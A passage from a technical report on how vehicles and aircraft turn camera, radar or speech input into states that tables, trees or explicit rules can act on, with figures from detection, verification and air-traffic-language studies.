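In all these experiments, the list of inputs came from a person or the game's memory. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes *iTRACE*, a method that produces the list automatically. The researchers gave GPT-4o, a neural network that processes both images and text (a vision-language model), a short description of a task and some example images, and asked which quantities a controller would need. For a skiing game, it listed the skier's horizontal position and speed, the position of the next gate and the position of the nearest tree. They asked 50 times and kept the most common answer.

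A second model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then wrote code to measure these quantities from the output of Segment Anything, a network that divides an image into objects. The researchers requested 50 versions of the code, ran them on 100 images and chose one from the largest group that gave identical results.

The code was about 20,000 times too slow for training a controller, so the researchers used it to label images and trained a small network on 7,000 of them to predict the code's outputs directly from an image. In operation, the network passes six or seven numbers to a tree. Each test in the tree reads one of those numbers, and each leaf computes the probability of every action from a weighted sum of a few of them.

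On the skiing game, a grid world and a simplified motorway, the trees scored close to a network that took the images directly as input, and higher than a small network given the same six or seven numbers. The tree's tests are readable, but the measurements they use come from a network that isn't readable in the same way. In the grid world, that network's outputs for four yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a wall ahead, agreed with the generated code in 97% to 100% of test images. This measures only how well the network copied the code. In the skiing game, some of the labelled examples used to write the code had decorations wrongly labelled as the skier.

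### Forests and boosted detectors that read images

Trees have nevertheless processed real images in widely used products. The best known is the Kinect, a depth camera that Microsoft sold for its games consoles. Jamie Shotton and colleagues at Microsoft described its body tracker in 2011. A forest of three trees classifies each pixel of a depth image as one of 31 body parts. Later steps combine these labels to estimate where the joints are.

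No test in the forest compares a single pixel with a threshold. To classify pixel x, a test compares the depth at two nearby points:

d(x + u / d(x)) − d(x + v / d(x))

Here d is the measured depth, and training chooses the offsets u and v along with the threshold. Because the offsets start from x, the same test works wherever the person stands in the picture. Dividing them by the depth moves the two points closer together when the person is further away and looks smaller. Clothing colour does not affect depth readings, and room lighting affects them little. The designers had therefore removed much of the irrelevant variation before training began.

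Training the trees still took a great deal of data. Each tree was 20 levels deep and could have about a million end points. Shotton and colleagues trained it on 300,000 computer-generated images and took 2,000 pixels from each, which gave 600 million examples, or roughly 570 per end point. Classification was still fast enough for a console, at about 200 frames per second, because each pixel went through only 20 tests per tree.

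Face detection became practical with a different combination of simple tests. Paul Viola and Michael Jones (2001) slid a window of 24 × 24 pixels over the image at many positions and scales. Each test added up the brightness in one rectangle and subtracted the total for a neighbouring one, which can show, for instance, that the eyes are darker than the cheeks. A sum over a rectangle combines many pixels in one number, and the computer can calculate it from four values in a table of running totals.

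Their training method, boosting, added one such test at a time and gave more weight to the examples that earlier tests had got wrong. The final detector had about 6,000 tests, arranged in 38 stages, but it rejected most windows after about ten tests. It found about 91% of the 507 faces in a standard set of photographs, with 50 false detections.

Piotr Dollár and colleagues (2014) used boosting to detect pedestrians. Fixed calculations first turned each image window into 5,120 measurements of colour, edge strength and edge direction. The detector then added the scores of 2,048 trees, each two tests deep. On one standard test set it missed about 17% of pedestrians, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates. Neural networks have since overtaken both detectors, but they show that threshold tests can work on images when engineers choose suitable measurements.

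An inspector could list all 8,192 end points in the pedestrian detector, but the detector's answer depends on the sum of 2,048 scores, and no single score decides it. The Kinect trees are closer to a list of cases, because each path ends in a set of probabilities for the body parts. But each path consists of up to 20 conditions on differences in depth, and no rule specifies which body part those conditions should imply, so the inspector could read every path without being able to tell which ones were wrong.

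### Networks of small tables and logic gates

Other researchers kept lookup tables but made them small and arranged thousands of them in layers. In *Learning and Memorization*, Satrajit Chatterjee (2018) built a network in which each table reads eight bits, chosen at random from the previous layer, and outputs one bit, so it has 2⁸ = 256 entries. Each entry stores the more common label among the training images that lead to it.

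Chatterjee tested the method on separating the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in black-and-white MNIST images. A single table over all 784 pixels would have 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, almost all of them empty, so it could only guess on a new image. Five layers of 1,024 small tables, with about 1.3 million entries, classified about 87% of new images correctly. The small tables generalise because many different images lead to the same entry. Later methods train the entries by gradual adjustment, as in an ordinary neural network. Alan Bacellar and colleagues (2024) reached about 98% on the full ten-digit task this way, using six-input tables.

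The 16 two-input logic gates that Ginsberg counted are lookup tables with four entries each. Felix Petersen and colleagues (2022) found a way to train networks of them. Each gate starts as a weighted mixture of all 16 operations, with values between 0 and 1 instead of bits. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the network's answers, and at the end each gate keeps only the operation with the largest weight. These networks classified 98.5% of MNIST digits correctly, but only 62% of CIFAR-10 images.

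In 2024 Petersen and colleagues arranged the gates so that the same small circuit runs at every position in the image. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 86.3% with 61 million gates, compared with 50.2% for a random forest on raw pixels and more than 99% for the best ordinary networks.

Each part of these systems is a small list that an inspector can read. The parts can combine in far more ways than any computer could list:

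| System | Parts that can be listed | Upper limit on combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Kinect forest | 3 trees with about a million end points each | 10^18 per pixel |
| Pedestrian detector | 2,048 trees with 4 end points each | 10^1,233 per window |
| Face detector | about 6,000 tests with 2 outcomes each | 10^1,806 per window |
| Network of eight-bit tables | 5,121 tables with 256 entries each | 10^236 images |

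Many of these combinations can never occur, because the tests use overlapping parts of the same image. Finding out which can occur is a hard search problem, similar to verifying a neural network.

### Convolution and depth

Ordinary neural networks for images rely on the same two ideas, repeated local calculations and many layers. A convolutional layer calculates a weighted sum over a small patch, such as 3 × 3 pixels, and applies the same weights at every position. With three colours, each calculation uses 27 weights and one constant. If the layer had one output per pixel of a 640 × 480 colour image, and each output had its own weight for every reading, it would need 307,200 × 921,600, or about 280 billion, weights.

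Convolution deals with both problems from the toy examples. Its weighted sum combines evidence from many pixels, so 25 weights and a threshold replace the majority tree's 10.4 million end points. It handles moving objects by applying the same 26 numbers at every position, and a later step can take the largest result to determine whether the pattern occurs anywhere. Sharing the weights also helps training, because an aircraft in one corner of a training image improves the weights that detect aircraft in every other corner.

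Convolution handles shifted objects imperfectly. Most convolutional networks reduce the resolution between layers by keeping only some positions, and Aharon Azulay and Yair Weiss showed in 2018 that moving an image by a single pixel can then change how a network classifies it. Vision transformers, which let distant parts of an image interact from the first layer, do as well as convolutional networks or better when they have enough training images, but they usually need more images to do so.

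Depth saves space because later layers can reuse the results of earlier ones. The first layers of a trained network typically respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to textures and parts of objects, and the last ones to whole objects. Many objects share the same edges and parts, so the network does not have to represent them separately for each object.

Some functions can be computed in stages, which requires much smaller lookup tables. A single table over eight inputs with 14 values each has 14⁸, or about 1.5 billion, cells. If the function can be split into stages, four tables can each combine two inputs, two more can combine those results, and a last one can give the answer. If every intermediate result also takes one of 14 values, the seven tables need only 7 × 14² = 1,372 cells in total.

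Tomaso Poggio, Hrushikesh Mhaskar and colleagues (2017) proved a similar result for neural networks. If a smooth function of d inputs is built from two-input functions in this way, a deep network with the same structure can approximate it to within ε using on the order of (d − 1) / ε² units. The general guarantee for a network with one hidden layer requires on the order of 1 / ε^d units. With eight inputs and an error of 0.1, that is about 700 units compared with 100 million, ignoring constant factors. The theorem applies only to functions with this structure, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network. No one has proved that recognising an aircraft in a photograph has this structure, although the success of deep networks suggests that it has a similar one.

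The seven small tables also show why a compact controller can be hard to check. An inspector can read all 1,372 entries. Suppose one entry turns the intermediate values 3 and 11 into 9. The inspector can decide whether it is correct if an engineer designed the tables and defined 9 as "closing at 9 to 10 metres per second". If training produced the tables, 9 has no agreed meaning, and the inspector can judge the entry only by its effect on the final action. This requires running the whole system on its inputs, which a computer could do in seconds for all 1.5 billion combinations of eight inputs, but not for every possible camera frame.

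## Does the limit force learned perception into the pipeline?

Nobody can check a controller on every possible camera frame, but a designer can still divide the work. A trained network estimates the state from the image, and a table or tree chooses the action. The argument that designers have no other option rests on four premises:

1. The right action depends on facts that no instrument reports directly, such as whether a pedestrian is in the road.
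2. No table or tree of practical size can work out those facts from raw sensor data.
3. No extractor that people write by hand is accurate enough.
4. Nobody can write a formal specification of "this image contains a pedestrian", so engineers have to fit the extractor to examples.

If all four premises are true, the pipeline needs a learned perception stage, though the designer can still put a table after it. The experiments with pixel thresholds and layered tables support the second premise, because trees and tables work well on images only when engineers supply suitable measurements or training arranges thousands of small parts in layers. Whether the other three premises hold depends much more on the task.

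### Instruments that report the state

ACAS X does not need learned perception for most of the aircraft it meets, because their transponder replies supply range and altitude. Bearing is harder to measure. The system estimates it from differences in the strength and phase of the reply, and Katz and colleagues note that the errors are correlated over time, so averaging a few readings does not remove them. Many aircraft also broadcast their satellite-derived position through ADS-B, but a collision avoidance system must validate it with a transponder reply before using it. Standard filtering formulas then turn the readings into a track, which provides the table's inputs without any image.

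Aircraft can also land without a view of the runway. The instrument landing system sends two overlapping radio beams along the runway's centreline, one carrying a 90-hertz tone and the other a 150-hertz tone. The tones are equally strong on the centreline, so the receiver finds the sideways error by subtracting one strength from the other. A second pair of beams gives the height error. Airliners have used these signals to land automatically since the 1960s.

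Where a camera is the only sensor, printed markers can make its images easy for hand-written code to read. AprilTag markers, which Edwin Olson introduced in 2011, have a pattern of black and white squares inside a black border. The code finds the border, corrects for the viewing angle and compares the squares with a list of valid patterns. One common set has 587 patterns of 36 squares, and any two differ in at least 11 squares at every rotation. If the code tolerates up to two misread squares, it accepts only about one random pattern in 44,000. The code can also calculate the marker's distance from its apparent size. In the 640-column camera described earlier, a marker half a metre wide that covers 55 pixels is 5 metres away.

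Another solution is to restrict the environment. Some warehouse robots navigate by codes on the floor in areas closed to people, and many driverless metro lines have doors along the platform edge, so people are rarely on the track. *Intelligent Agents* says that a more restricted environment is easier to design for, and gives the example of a taxi that works only in Southern California, where snow is seldom a problem.

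All these methods require someone to prepare the site or equip the other vehicle. Katz and colleagues point out that gliders and ultralights may carry no transponder. Balloons, rogue drones, pedestrians, deer and debris on the road will not broadcast their positions either. Small drones often cannot carry the equipment to detect others. Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Demonstrating ViSafe* that the size, weight, power use and cost of transponders, radar and ADS-B make them unsuitable for small drones.

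Detecting a glider that has no transponder does not always require learned perception. A larger aircraft can carry radar, which measures range without a reply from the glider, and ACAS X accepts radar tracks as well as transponder replies. Whether the first premise holds therefore depends on the vehicle's payload and budget as well as on the facts it needs.

### How far hand-written extractors get

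Engineers can use radar to detect objects and measure their range and closing speed without training data. The delay of an echo gives the range, and the change in its frequency gives the closing speed. For a 77-gigahertz car radar, a closing speed of 10 metres per second shifts the frequency by about 5,100 hertz. A standard detector compares each echo with the average of those around it and reports an object if the ratio exceeds a threshold. Carmakers have sold cruise control based on such methods since the 1990s.

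The braking table has only two inputs, range and closing speed, but the system must also identify what is ahead. Radar measures the distance correctly but cannot reliably identify the object, because a stopped car and a metal sign over the road can produce similar echoes. Many systems ignored stationary objects to avoid constant false alarms, and owner's manuals warn that cruise control may not brake for a stopped vehicle.

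Lidar processing has a similar division. A simple program can remove the ground points and group the remaining points that lie within a set distance of each other into objects. In 2007, six cars completed the Urban Challenge, a 60-mile race through a mock town, using largely hand-written processing of lidar and radar, but the course had no pedestrians. In 2021, Yiming Zhao and colleagues used a trained network to label each point in a standard set of street scans as car, person, road and so on, and a traditional clustering algorithm to separate one car or person from the next. The combination outperformed all the fully learned systems published at the time, so a hand-written rule was good enough to separate objects, although labeling them still required a trained network.

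The gap is wider with cameras. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to place each photograph in one of 1,000 categories. The winning neural network missed the correct category in 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the best entry with hand-designed measurements. Object detection improved in the same way two years later, when Ross Girshick and colleagues raised the average precision on a standard test from 33.7% to 58.5%. Average precision reflects both missed objects and false detections. Engineers designed the measurements for the older methods in these tests, but the weights were learned in training, so a program written entirely by hand would probably have done worse.

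Spotting a distant aircraft against the sky is an intermediate case. Kapoor and colleagues describe the traditional steps: align successive frames to cancel the camera's own movement, subtract the background, highlight small specks and discard those that don't persist. In 2018, Jasmin James and colleagues added a trained network's output to hand-crafted measurements like these. On recorded flights, the average detection range rose by 299 metres to 2,527 metres, with no additional false alarms. The hand-crafted method alone had reached about 88% of that distance. For two light aircraft approaching head-on at 50 metres per second each, the increase gives 3 more seconds of warning. That is useful, but it does not show that the older method was inadequate.

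Whether a hand-written extractor is accurate enough depends on what it has to extract. It can measure the distance to the nearest surface, and it may find a speck in a clear sky, but no published test suggests that it can recognise pedestrians in ordinary streets as well as a trained network.

### The missing specification

To verify a network, engineers have to state which inputs a requirement covers and which outputs are acceptable for them. This is easy for ACAS Xu, where "the intruder is directly behind and slower" is a set of limits on bearing, heading and speed. The corresponding requirement for a camera would be that the network reports a pedestrian whenever the image contains one. The acceptable output is clear, but nobody can describe the set of images that contain a pedestrian in terms of 921,600 pixel readings.

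*Generate and Verify* (2020) concludes that most desirable properties of perception networks cannot be formally specified. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) adds that this lack of specifications affects ordinary engineering as well as proof, because unit tests and modular design also depend on stating what each part should do.

One proposal is to reverse the direction. It is hard to define which images contain a pedestrian, but a simulator can draw a pedestrian at a chosen place. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, use this to write a specification. Let g be the simulator, which turns a scene description s into an image, and f the perception network. The requirement is that

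f(g(s)) = the relevant facts in s, for every s the simulator accepts.

A verifier can then cover every image that the simulator could produce, including those that nobody has generated. Girard-Satabin and colleagues proved such a property for a toy version of a car's perception system. The proof does not cover images the simulator cannot produce. A full driving simulator is also a far larger program than the toy one and has its own errors.

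*Generate and Verify* replaces the hand-built simulator with a generative network that learns to draw images from a few settings. If the check fails, it usually returns the settings that caused the failure. The generator can then draw the image that the perception network gets wrong, which makes the failure easy to inspect. However, the result depends on how well the generator imitates the camera.

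*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second network to recognise the relevant inputs. For example, if one network drives a car and another recognises stop signs, the first must slow down whenever the second reports a stop sign. A proof of this property would show that the networks agree, but the property still holds if neither recognises a snow-covered sign and the car drives on. The paper recommends training the two networks on different data to reduce shared errors, and suggests that regulators could supply reference networks. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) took a similar approach with an Audi network that computes a car's next position and direction. They trained a small addition near the network's output to recognise the input condition, so examples again defined that condition.

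Other proposals specify how much error the rest of the system can tolerate, without defining a pedestrian. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses perception contracts, which assign to each true state a set of permitted estimates. If the true distance is 30 metres, for instance, the contract might permit estimates from 27 to 33 metres. The perception stage's estimates have to stay within this set for a stated range of conditions, and the controller has to keep the vehicle safe for every estimate in the set.

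A similar calculation can determine how many consecutive missed detections are dangerous. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracking software forgets an object after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If each frame had an independent 10% chance of a miss, the probability of 14 in a row would be 1 in 10¹⁴. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a network that misses the stopped vehicle once is likely to miss it again, and the true probability could be many orders of magnitude higher.

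Engineers can also state a requirement in terms of probability. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) translates one such requirement into logic, that a runway detector, once accurate, must stay accurate for 10 time units with a probability above 99%. The requirement specifies the time and probability precisely, but "accurate" still has to be defined by measurement. It is also a weak guarantee over long periods, since a detector that only just met it in each successive 10-unit period would have a 37% chance of staying accurate for 1,000 units.

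*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) sets a standard that depends only on the action. Its system examines selected parts of an image in detail and aims to choose the action it would choose after examining the whole frame. Many differences in the detected objects don't affect the action, but a single missed object can. However, the standard of comparison is another learned detector, so a system that meets the standard perfectly can still repeat that detector's mistakes.

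The missing specification does not by itself force anyone to use learning, since a hand-written lidar program may work well enough without a formal definition of a car. But without a definition, programmers have no rule to implement for recognising pedestrians, while people can easily label examples to train a network. The missing definition also makes the trained network hard to verify, because the labels define the right answer only for the images that someone has labelled.

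The argument therefore holds for a car that must recognise pedestrians with a camera on public roads, and probably for a small drone that must find other aircraft by camera against a cluttered background. It fails for an airliner flying among aircraft with transponders, a robot that follows printed markers, or a machine that only has to stop before it touches anything.

### Spoken clearances as a test case

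Spoken air traffic instructions are a test of the same argument on language. A clearance such as "climb to flight level 350 after passing RIVER" has to be converted into fields, including the aircraft, action, level and condition, before fixed rules can use it. Air traffic controllers can avoid this conversion by sending digital messages that already have fields, as they routinely do over the oceans, but they still give most instructions near airports by voice.

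*The HAAWAII Framework for Automatic Speech Understanding of Air Traffic Communication* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built for this purpose. One component turns speech into words, and another turns the words into commands, using a vocabulary agreed among European air traffic organisations. Given perfect transcripts, the second component recovered 97–99% of commands from simulator recordings and 89–92% from real operations rooms. With automatic transcription in real time, the rate for controllers was about 90%.

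Part of this success comes from instruments. The system gets a short list of nearby aircraft from surveillance data and only has to match the spoken callsign to an entry on it. Without that list, the recognition rate fell by more than 20 percentage points.

General-purpose language models do less well without special preparation. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham et al., 2026) tested eight models on 500 transcribed utterances from the United States and Europe. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria et al., 2026) used 1,000 utterances from ground control at Singapore's Changi Airport. Both studies counted how often a model recovered the action and every required field.

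| Test | Entirely correct |
|---|---|
| 500 transcripts, best model given only field definitions | 44% |
| Same transcripts, best model also given rules and examples | 61% |
| Same transcripts, best model after further training | 60% |
| 1,000 Changi transcripts, best model given only field definitions | 42% |
| Changi recordings, general speech recognisers followed by GPT-4o-mini | 0% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the purpose-built system's 90%, because that figure counts single commands and an utterance may contain several. Some of the errors are minor, such as including a neighbouring word in a field. The 0% result came from combining recognisers not adapted to air traffic speech with a small model that got only 16% right on perfect transcripts, so it is a poor guide to what better systems could do.

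The conditions are a more serious problem. Four models given only definitions recovered 19% of the conditions exactly, and adding rules and examples raised this to 54%. If a model omits "after passing RIVER", the remaining fields still form a valid clearance, but it permits the climb too early.

The same 2026 study of 500 utterances also tested whether models could judge a pilot's readback, in which the pilot repeats the clearance to confirm it. Fine-tuned models correctly judged 93–95% of 1,000 constructed readbacks. Models given no examples or further training scored 71–79%, only 1–9 points above what a program would score by rejecting every readback, since 70% of them contained errors.

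Human controllers make mistakes too. They normally enter their commands on the radar display by hand, and Helmke and colleagues cite trials in which 11% of the entries were missing or wrong, compared with 4% when speech recognition filled in the display. An extractor can therefore improve on current practice even if it is far too unreliable to control anything alone.

### What fixed rules can do with extracted fields

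Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, placed exact rules behind a language model. The model turns each radio message into fields, and the program combines these with aircraft positions in a timed record. Each rule is a formula over that record. One requires that

if a controller tells aircraft a to descend to level ℓ at time t, the pilot of a must read back ℓ by t + 30 seconds.

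Other rules require a clearance before landing or forbid a descent shortly after the collision avoidance system has ordered a climb. Each violation report lists the rule broken, the time and the facts responsible, so a controller can check it.

To test the rules alone, the researchers altered 255 real events in known ways, such as by removing a readback or delaying it half a second past the deadline. The monitor gave the expected verdict in all 1,495 cases. The researchers then tested the full pipeline on three busy hours at an airport near Pittsburgh, in which human reviewers found 12 violations. The counts below were calculated from the published precision and recall.

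| Language model that extracts the fields | Violations found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with step-by-step reasoning | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 6 |
| Gemma4-26B | 4 | 6 |

The rules were the same in every row, so all the variation came from the extraction. With only 12 violations, the rates are rough, but the difference between 11 and 4 is large. Luvini and colleagues recommend Qwen2.5-7B for live use because it takes about 0.3 seconds per message instead of 1.6, although it missed a third of the violations.

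Fixed rules can catch an extraction error if it contradicts something else. The system Helmke and colleagues describe rejects a radio frequency not in use in the area, and it does not accept both a left and a right turn from the same message. Checking each command this way raised the recognition rate for pilots around London from 83.6% to 84.8% and lowered the error rate from 7.2% to 6.7%. The improvement is small because most wrong fields are plausible.

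One error involved two aircraft, Lufthansa 446 and Lufthansa 457. The controller addressed 446, but the recogniser transcribed the callsign as "four five six", which differs from each by one digit. The system had matched the previous message to 457, so it selected 457 again. This produced a valid command for a real aircraft nearby, which would not fail a plausibility check.

A missing field can also prevent a rule from applying. If Luvini and colleagues' program cannot interpret an instruction or identify the aircraft, it discards the message. The readback rule then has no instruction to apply to, so it reports no violation. If the extractor makes the same mistake in the instruction and the readback, the two match and the monitor accepts them.

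The rules can be valuable when the fields are right. Luvini and colleagues reconstructed the 2002 Überlingen collision from the official report and ran it through the monitor. The monitor flagged the crew's descent five seconds after their collision avoidance system told them to climb, and about half a minute before the aircraft collided. Because the inputs came from investigators, this tests the rules but not the extraction.

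### Why keep an explicit decision stage?

If the pipeline already contains a network, an engineer might let the network choose the action too. In principle, the best such end-to-end controller does at least as well as a perception stage f followed by a table π, because π(f(x)) is itself a function from the image x to an action.

The loss at the interface can be large. Suppose that braking carries a penalty of 1 and hitting a pedestrian a penalty of 100. The car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above 1%. If the detector reports a pedestrian only when the probability is above 50%, the table receives the same input for a 20% probability as for an empty road. Driving on then has an expected penalty of 20, compared with 1 for braking. Reporting the probability itself would solve this problem, and ACAS X similarly gives its decision logic a set of weighted possible states.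 But each quantity added to the interface enlarges the table.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, defended end-to-end driving in an October 2025 post. He estimated that the network receives about two billion input tokens (small pieces of data) from 30 seconds of video and other sensors, and reduces them to two outputs, steering and acceleration. He argued that the boundary between perception and planning is hard to define, using the example of birds that want to cross the road and birds that want to stay where they are. A list of objects might describe both groups as stationary birds 20 metres ahead, although a driver would treat them differently. Engineers could add a field for the birds' intentions, but only if they anticipated the need for it.

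Other developers keep some explicit structure. In January 2026, Nvidia announced driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA that runs two systems in parallel. An end-to-end network does most of the driving, and a conventional system provides safety limits and a backup. In the design Waymo described in December 2025, networks exchange learned codes and can train as a single system, but they also produce an explicit description of objects and the road, which helps with checking the car's behaviour. A separate onboard layer checks the planned path.

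Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the company published in 2017, is an explicit rule that can run beside any planner. To follow another car safely, a vehicle must keep a distance of at least

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B.

Here v is the car's own speed, u is the speed of the car ahead, and ρ is the car's response time, during which it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or more, while the car ahead may brake at up to B. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the formula gives 29 metres. An inspector can check the formula by hand and test whether the controller obeys it.

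However, the rule depends on accurate perception. If the perception stage overestimates the speed of the car ahead by 2 metres per second, the required distance falls to 24 metres, and if it misses the car, the rule does not apply. A safety rule can therefore catch the planner's errors but not errors in a detector they share. Separate sensors or a separately developed detector would help, as long as they don't fail in the same conditions as the originals.

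Some evidence suggests that planners built on explicit rules can drive well when their inputs are good. In 2023, Daniel Dauner and colleagues won the nuPlan challenge, a simulated driving contest, with a largely rule-based planner. The planner generated 15 candidate paths, simulated each one and scored them for safety and progress. Learned planners have since matched its results. The contest gave every planner the positions of other road users, so it could not measure what information is lost when a scene is reduced to a list of objects.

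A divided design is easier to investigate after a failure, because engineers can compare the recorded state with what was there. If the state was wrong, perception was at fault, and if it was right, they can look up the decision. An end-to-end network can also output a list of objects, as Elluswamy says Tesla's can, but nothing guarantees that its steering depends on that list.

The explicit stage can calculate actions instead of looking them up in a table. Kapoor and colleagues' controller calculates each avoidance manoeuvre during flight, partly because a drone in crowded airspace needs a finer choice of actions, which could make a table prohibitively large. The controller still works with a few quantities, such as the intruder's distance, direction and speed, and testers can measure each independently with a satellite receiver on the intruder. Driving is harder to divide into a perception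 stage and an explicit stage, because nobody has a complete list of the facts a driver needs, and no instrument can check some of them, such as whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb.

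## Tabular decisions behind a learned detector

A camera-equipped aircraft can still choose its actions from a table if a network first extracts the table's few inputs. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) simulated such an aircraft, in which a trained detector feeds a controller loosely based on ACAS X.

### From camera frame to advisory

The table has five inputs: whether an intruder is present, its relative altitude, its relative vertical rate, the time to loss of horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. The ACAS X list does not include the presence input. The three possible advisories are "clear of conflict", a climb at 8 metres per second, and a descent at the same rate.

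Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at 50 metres per second each, and the intruder is 10 metres lower. Ten seconds before they meet, they are 1,000 metres apart, and the system works through these steps:

1. The camera records an image.
2. A detection network with 7.2 million parameters searches the image and returns a box around any aircraft it finds, along with a confidence score.
3. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system marks an intruder as present and interrogates it by radio for the rest of the state.
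4. The controller looks up this state in the table and finds "climb".
5. The aircraft accelerates to a climb of 8 metres per second.

A near miss in this study means less than 50 metres of vertical separation and less than 100 metres of horizontal separation, so the aircraft has to gain another 40 metres. That takes 5 seconds at the full climb rate, plus the time needed to reach that rate. If the network misses the intruder, the table receives "no intruder" as its input, the advisory is "clear of conflict", and the aircraft flies on. The network may detect the intruder in the next image, but a first detection 4 seconds before the two meet is too late.

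The radio interrogation isolates the effect of missed detections, because every other input is correct. It also makes the experiment somewhat artificial, since the system doesn't need a camera to find an aircraft that answers by radio. For a glider without a transponder, the system would need a tracker, which combines detections from successive frames to estimate position and speed.

Kapoor and colleagues' drone system, ViSafe, tracks an intruding aircraft with two Kalman filters, one for distance and one for direction. A Kalman filter predicts the next reading from the previous ones, then corrects its prediction when the reading arrives. ViSafe's detection network also estimates the aircraft's distance from the image, but this estimate is much noisier than the direction, which follows from the aircraft's place in the picture. When a single filter handled both, the errors in distance made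 the direction less accurate.

### Looking up an action for an uncertain state

Even a good tracker leaves some doubt about the state. TCAS uses only the tracker's best estimate. ACAS X uses a belief state, which is a list of possible states with a probability for each. As Katz and colleagues explain in their 2025 review, its lookup follows a method called QMDP, which averages the table's scores over the belief:

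score(b, a) = Σ b(s) × score(s, a)

Here b(s) is the probability of state s, and the sum runs over all states in the belief. The controller then takes the action with the best average.

The invented altitude grid from the start of this report shows the effect. Lower scores are better. The first three rows below repeat the grid's scores one step before the aircraft meet. The last two rows average those scores for two different beliefs, each written as the probabilities of "above", "same altitude" and "below", in that order.

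| | No alert | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own aircraft one row above | 10 | 1 | 81 |
| Same altitude | 80 | 11 | 11 |
| Own aircraft one row below | 10 | 81 | 1 |
| Belief of 50%, 40%, 10% | 38 | 13 | 45 |
| Belief of 40%, 20%, 40% | 24 | 35 | 35 |

The controller climbs under the first belief but issues no alert under the second, even though an instruction would be better in each of the three states if the controller knew which one was true. Climbing from below or descending from above would probably cause a collision, and the second belief makes those mistakes too likely.

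The controller can therefore choose an action it would not take based on any single entry, as it can when blending between grid points. An inspector has to check its decisions for beliefs as well as states, and probability can be divided among even three states in infinitely many ways.

QMDP also assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action, so it assigns no value to improving the estimate, for example by turning to bring a poorly seen aircraft into better view.

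### Aircraft that the detector never reports

Averaging scores over a belief works for noise in range, bearing or altitude because the true state is usually among the belief's candidate states. But the tracker starts a belief only after a detection, so the controller has no scores to average for an aircraft the detector misses.

Always assuming that an unseen aircraft could be nearby doesn't solve this unless the belief also includes where the aircraft is likely to be. Suppose it is equally likely to be at the same altitude, or one or two rows above or below. The average score in the grid is then 20 for no alert and 21 for either a climb or a descent. Either instruction avoids a collision at one altitude but causes one at another, equally likely altitude, and it adds a penalty of 1.

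A faint detection is much more useful because it gives a location. Suppose the network finds a speck that has a 2% chance of being an aircraft at the same altitude. If there is no aircraft, no alert scores 0 and a climb scores 1. The average score is then 0.02 × 80 = 1.6 for no alert and 0.02 × 11 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.2 for a climb, so the controller should choose the lower score and climb. As with the pedestrian detector, this works only if the detector passes on its probability estimate instead of applying a threshold. The estimates must also be accurate, so that about 2% of the specks given a 2% chance are aircraft.

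### Training a detector on the cost of its mistakes

Ordinary training treats all missed aircraft the same, although many misses have no consequences. Corso and colleagues instead calculated how much harm each miss would cause once it reached the controller.

In the altitude grid, the controller gives no alert when the detector misses, so the penalty for a miss is the score for no alert minus the best available score. One step before the meeting, this penalty is 80 − 11 = 69 at equal altitude, 10 − 1 = 9 one row away, and zero two or more rows away.

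The full calculation uses the same kind of dynamic programming as the controller's table. It treats each perception error as an action in a Markov decision process and computes the risk ρ(s, ε), the expected later cost of making error ε in state s. Because later frames may also contain misses, the researchers first used 10,000 images to measure how often an ordinary detector missed intruders in different positions. A setting called α makes the calculation more cautious by averaging over only the worst outcomes. With about 108,000 grid states, the calculation took under 10 seconds. It would not have been possible over raw images, so the short list of inputs helps with training the detector as well as checking the table.

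A missed detection does the most harm when there is just enough time left to escape, and almost none when a collision is moments away, because a detection would no longer change the outcome.

Corso and colleagues used these costs in two ways. One was to add the risk to the network's ordinary loss L:

L_R = L + λ × ρ(s, ε)

The constant λ sets how much the risk counts. Training relies on measuring how a small change in the network's output changes the loss, but a small change usually doesn't cross the detector's yes-or-no threshold, so the risk would stay the same. The researchers therefore blended the risks of detecting and missing the aircraft in proportion to the confidence score.

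They also generated more training images of the states in which errors matter most. The weight of a state was

w(s) = (highest risk of any error in s) − (risk of no error in s).

They first tested both ideas on a simulated pendulum that a motor keeps upright, with a network estimating its angle and speed from images. If the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to one side, an estimate of 0.4 still makes the motor push the right way, but an estimate of zero makes it do nothing. Ordinary training penalises these errors equally because they are the same size. With the risk term, the average time before the pendulum fell too far rose from 234 steps to 492, out of a maximum of 500. With only 50 training examples, choosing them by risk raised the average from 152 to 500. These results are for the best values of α. The most cautious setting gave 391 steps in the first test and 273 in the second, probably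 because it treated many states as hopeless.

The aircraft detector was tested in 1,000 simulated encounters, all of which would end in a near miss without an advisory. A separate set of images was used to measure its precision (the share of reported aircraft that were real) and recall (the share of real aircraft that it found).

| Training method | Near misses compared with ordinary training | Precision | Recall |
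|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Risk added to the loss | slightly fewer | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| More images of risky states | 33% fewer | 0.77 | 0.39 |
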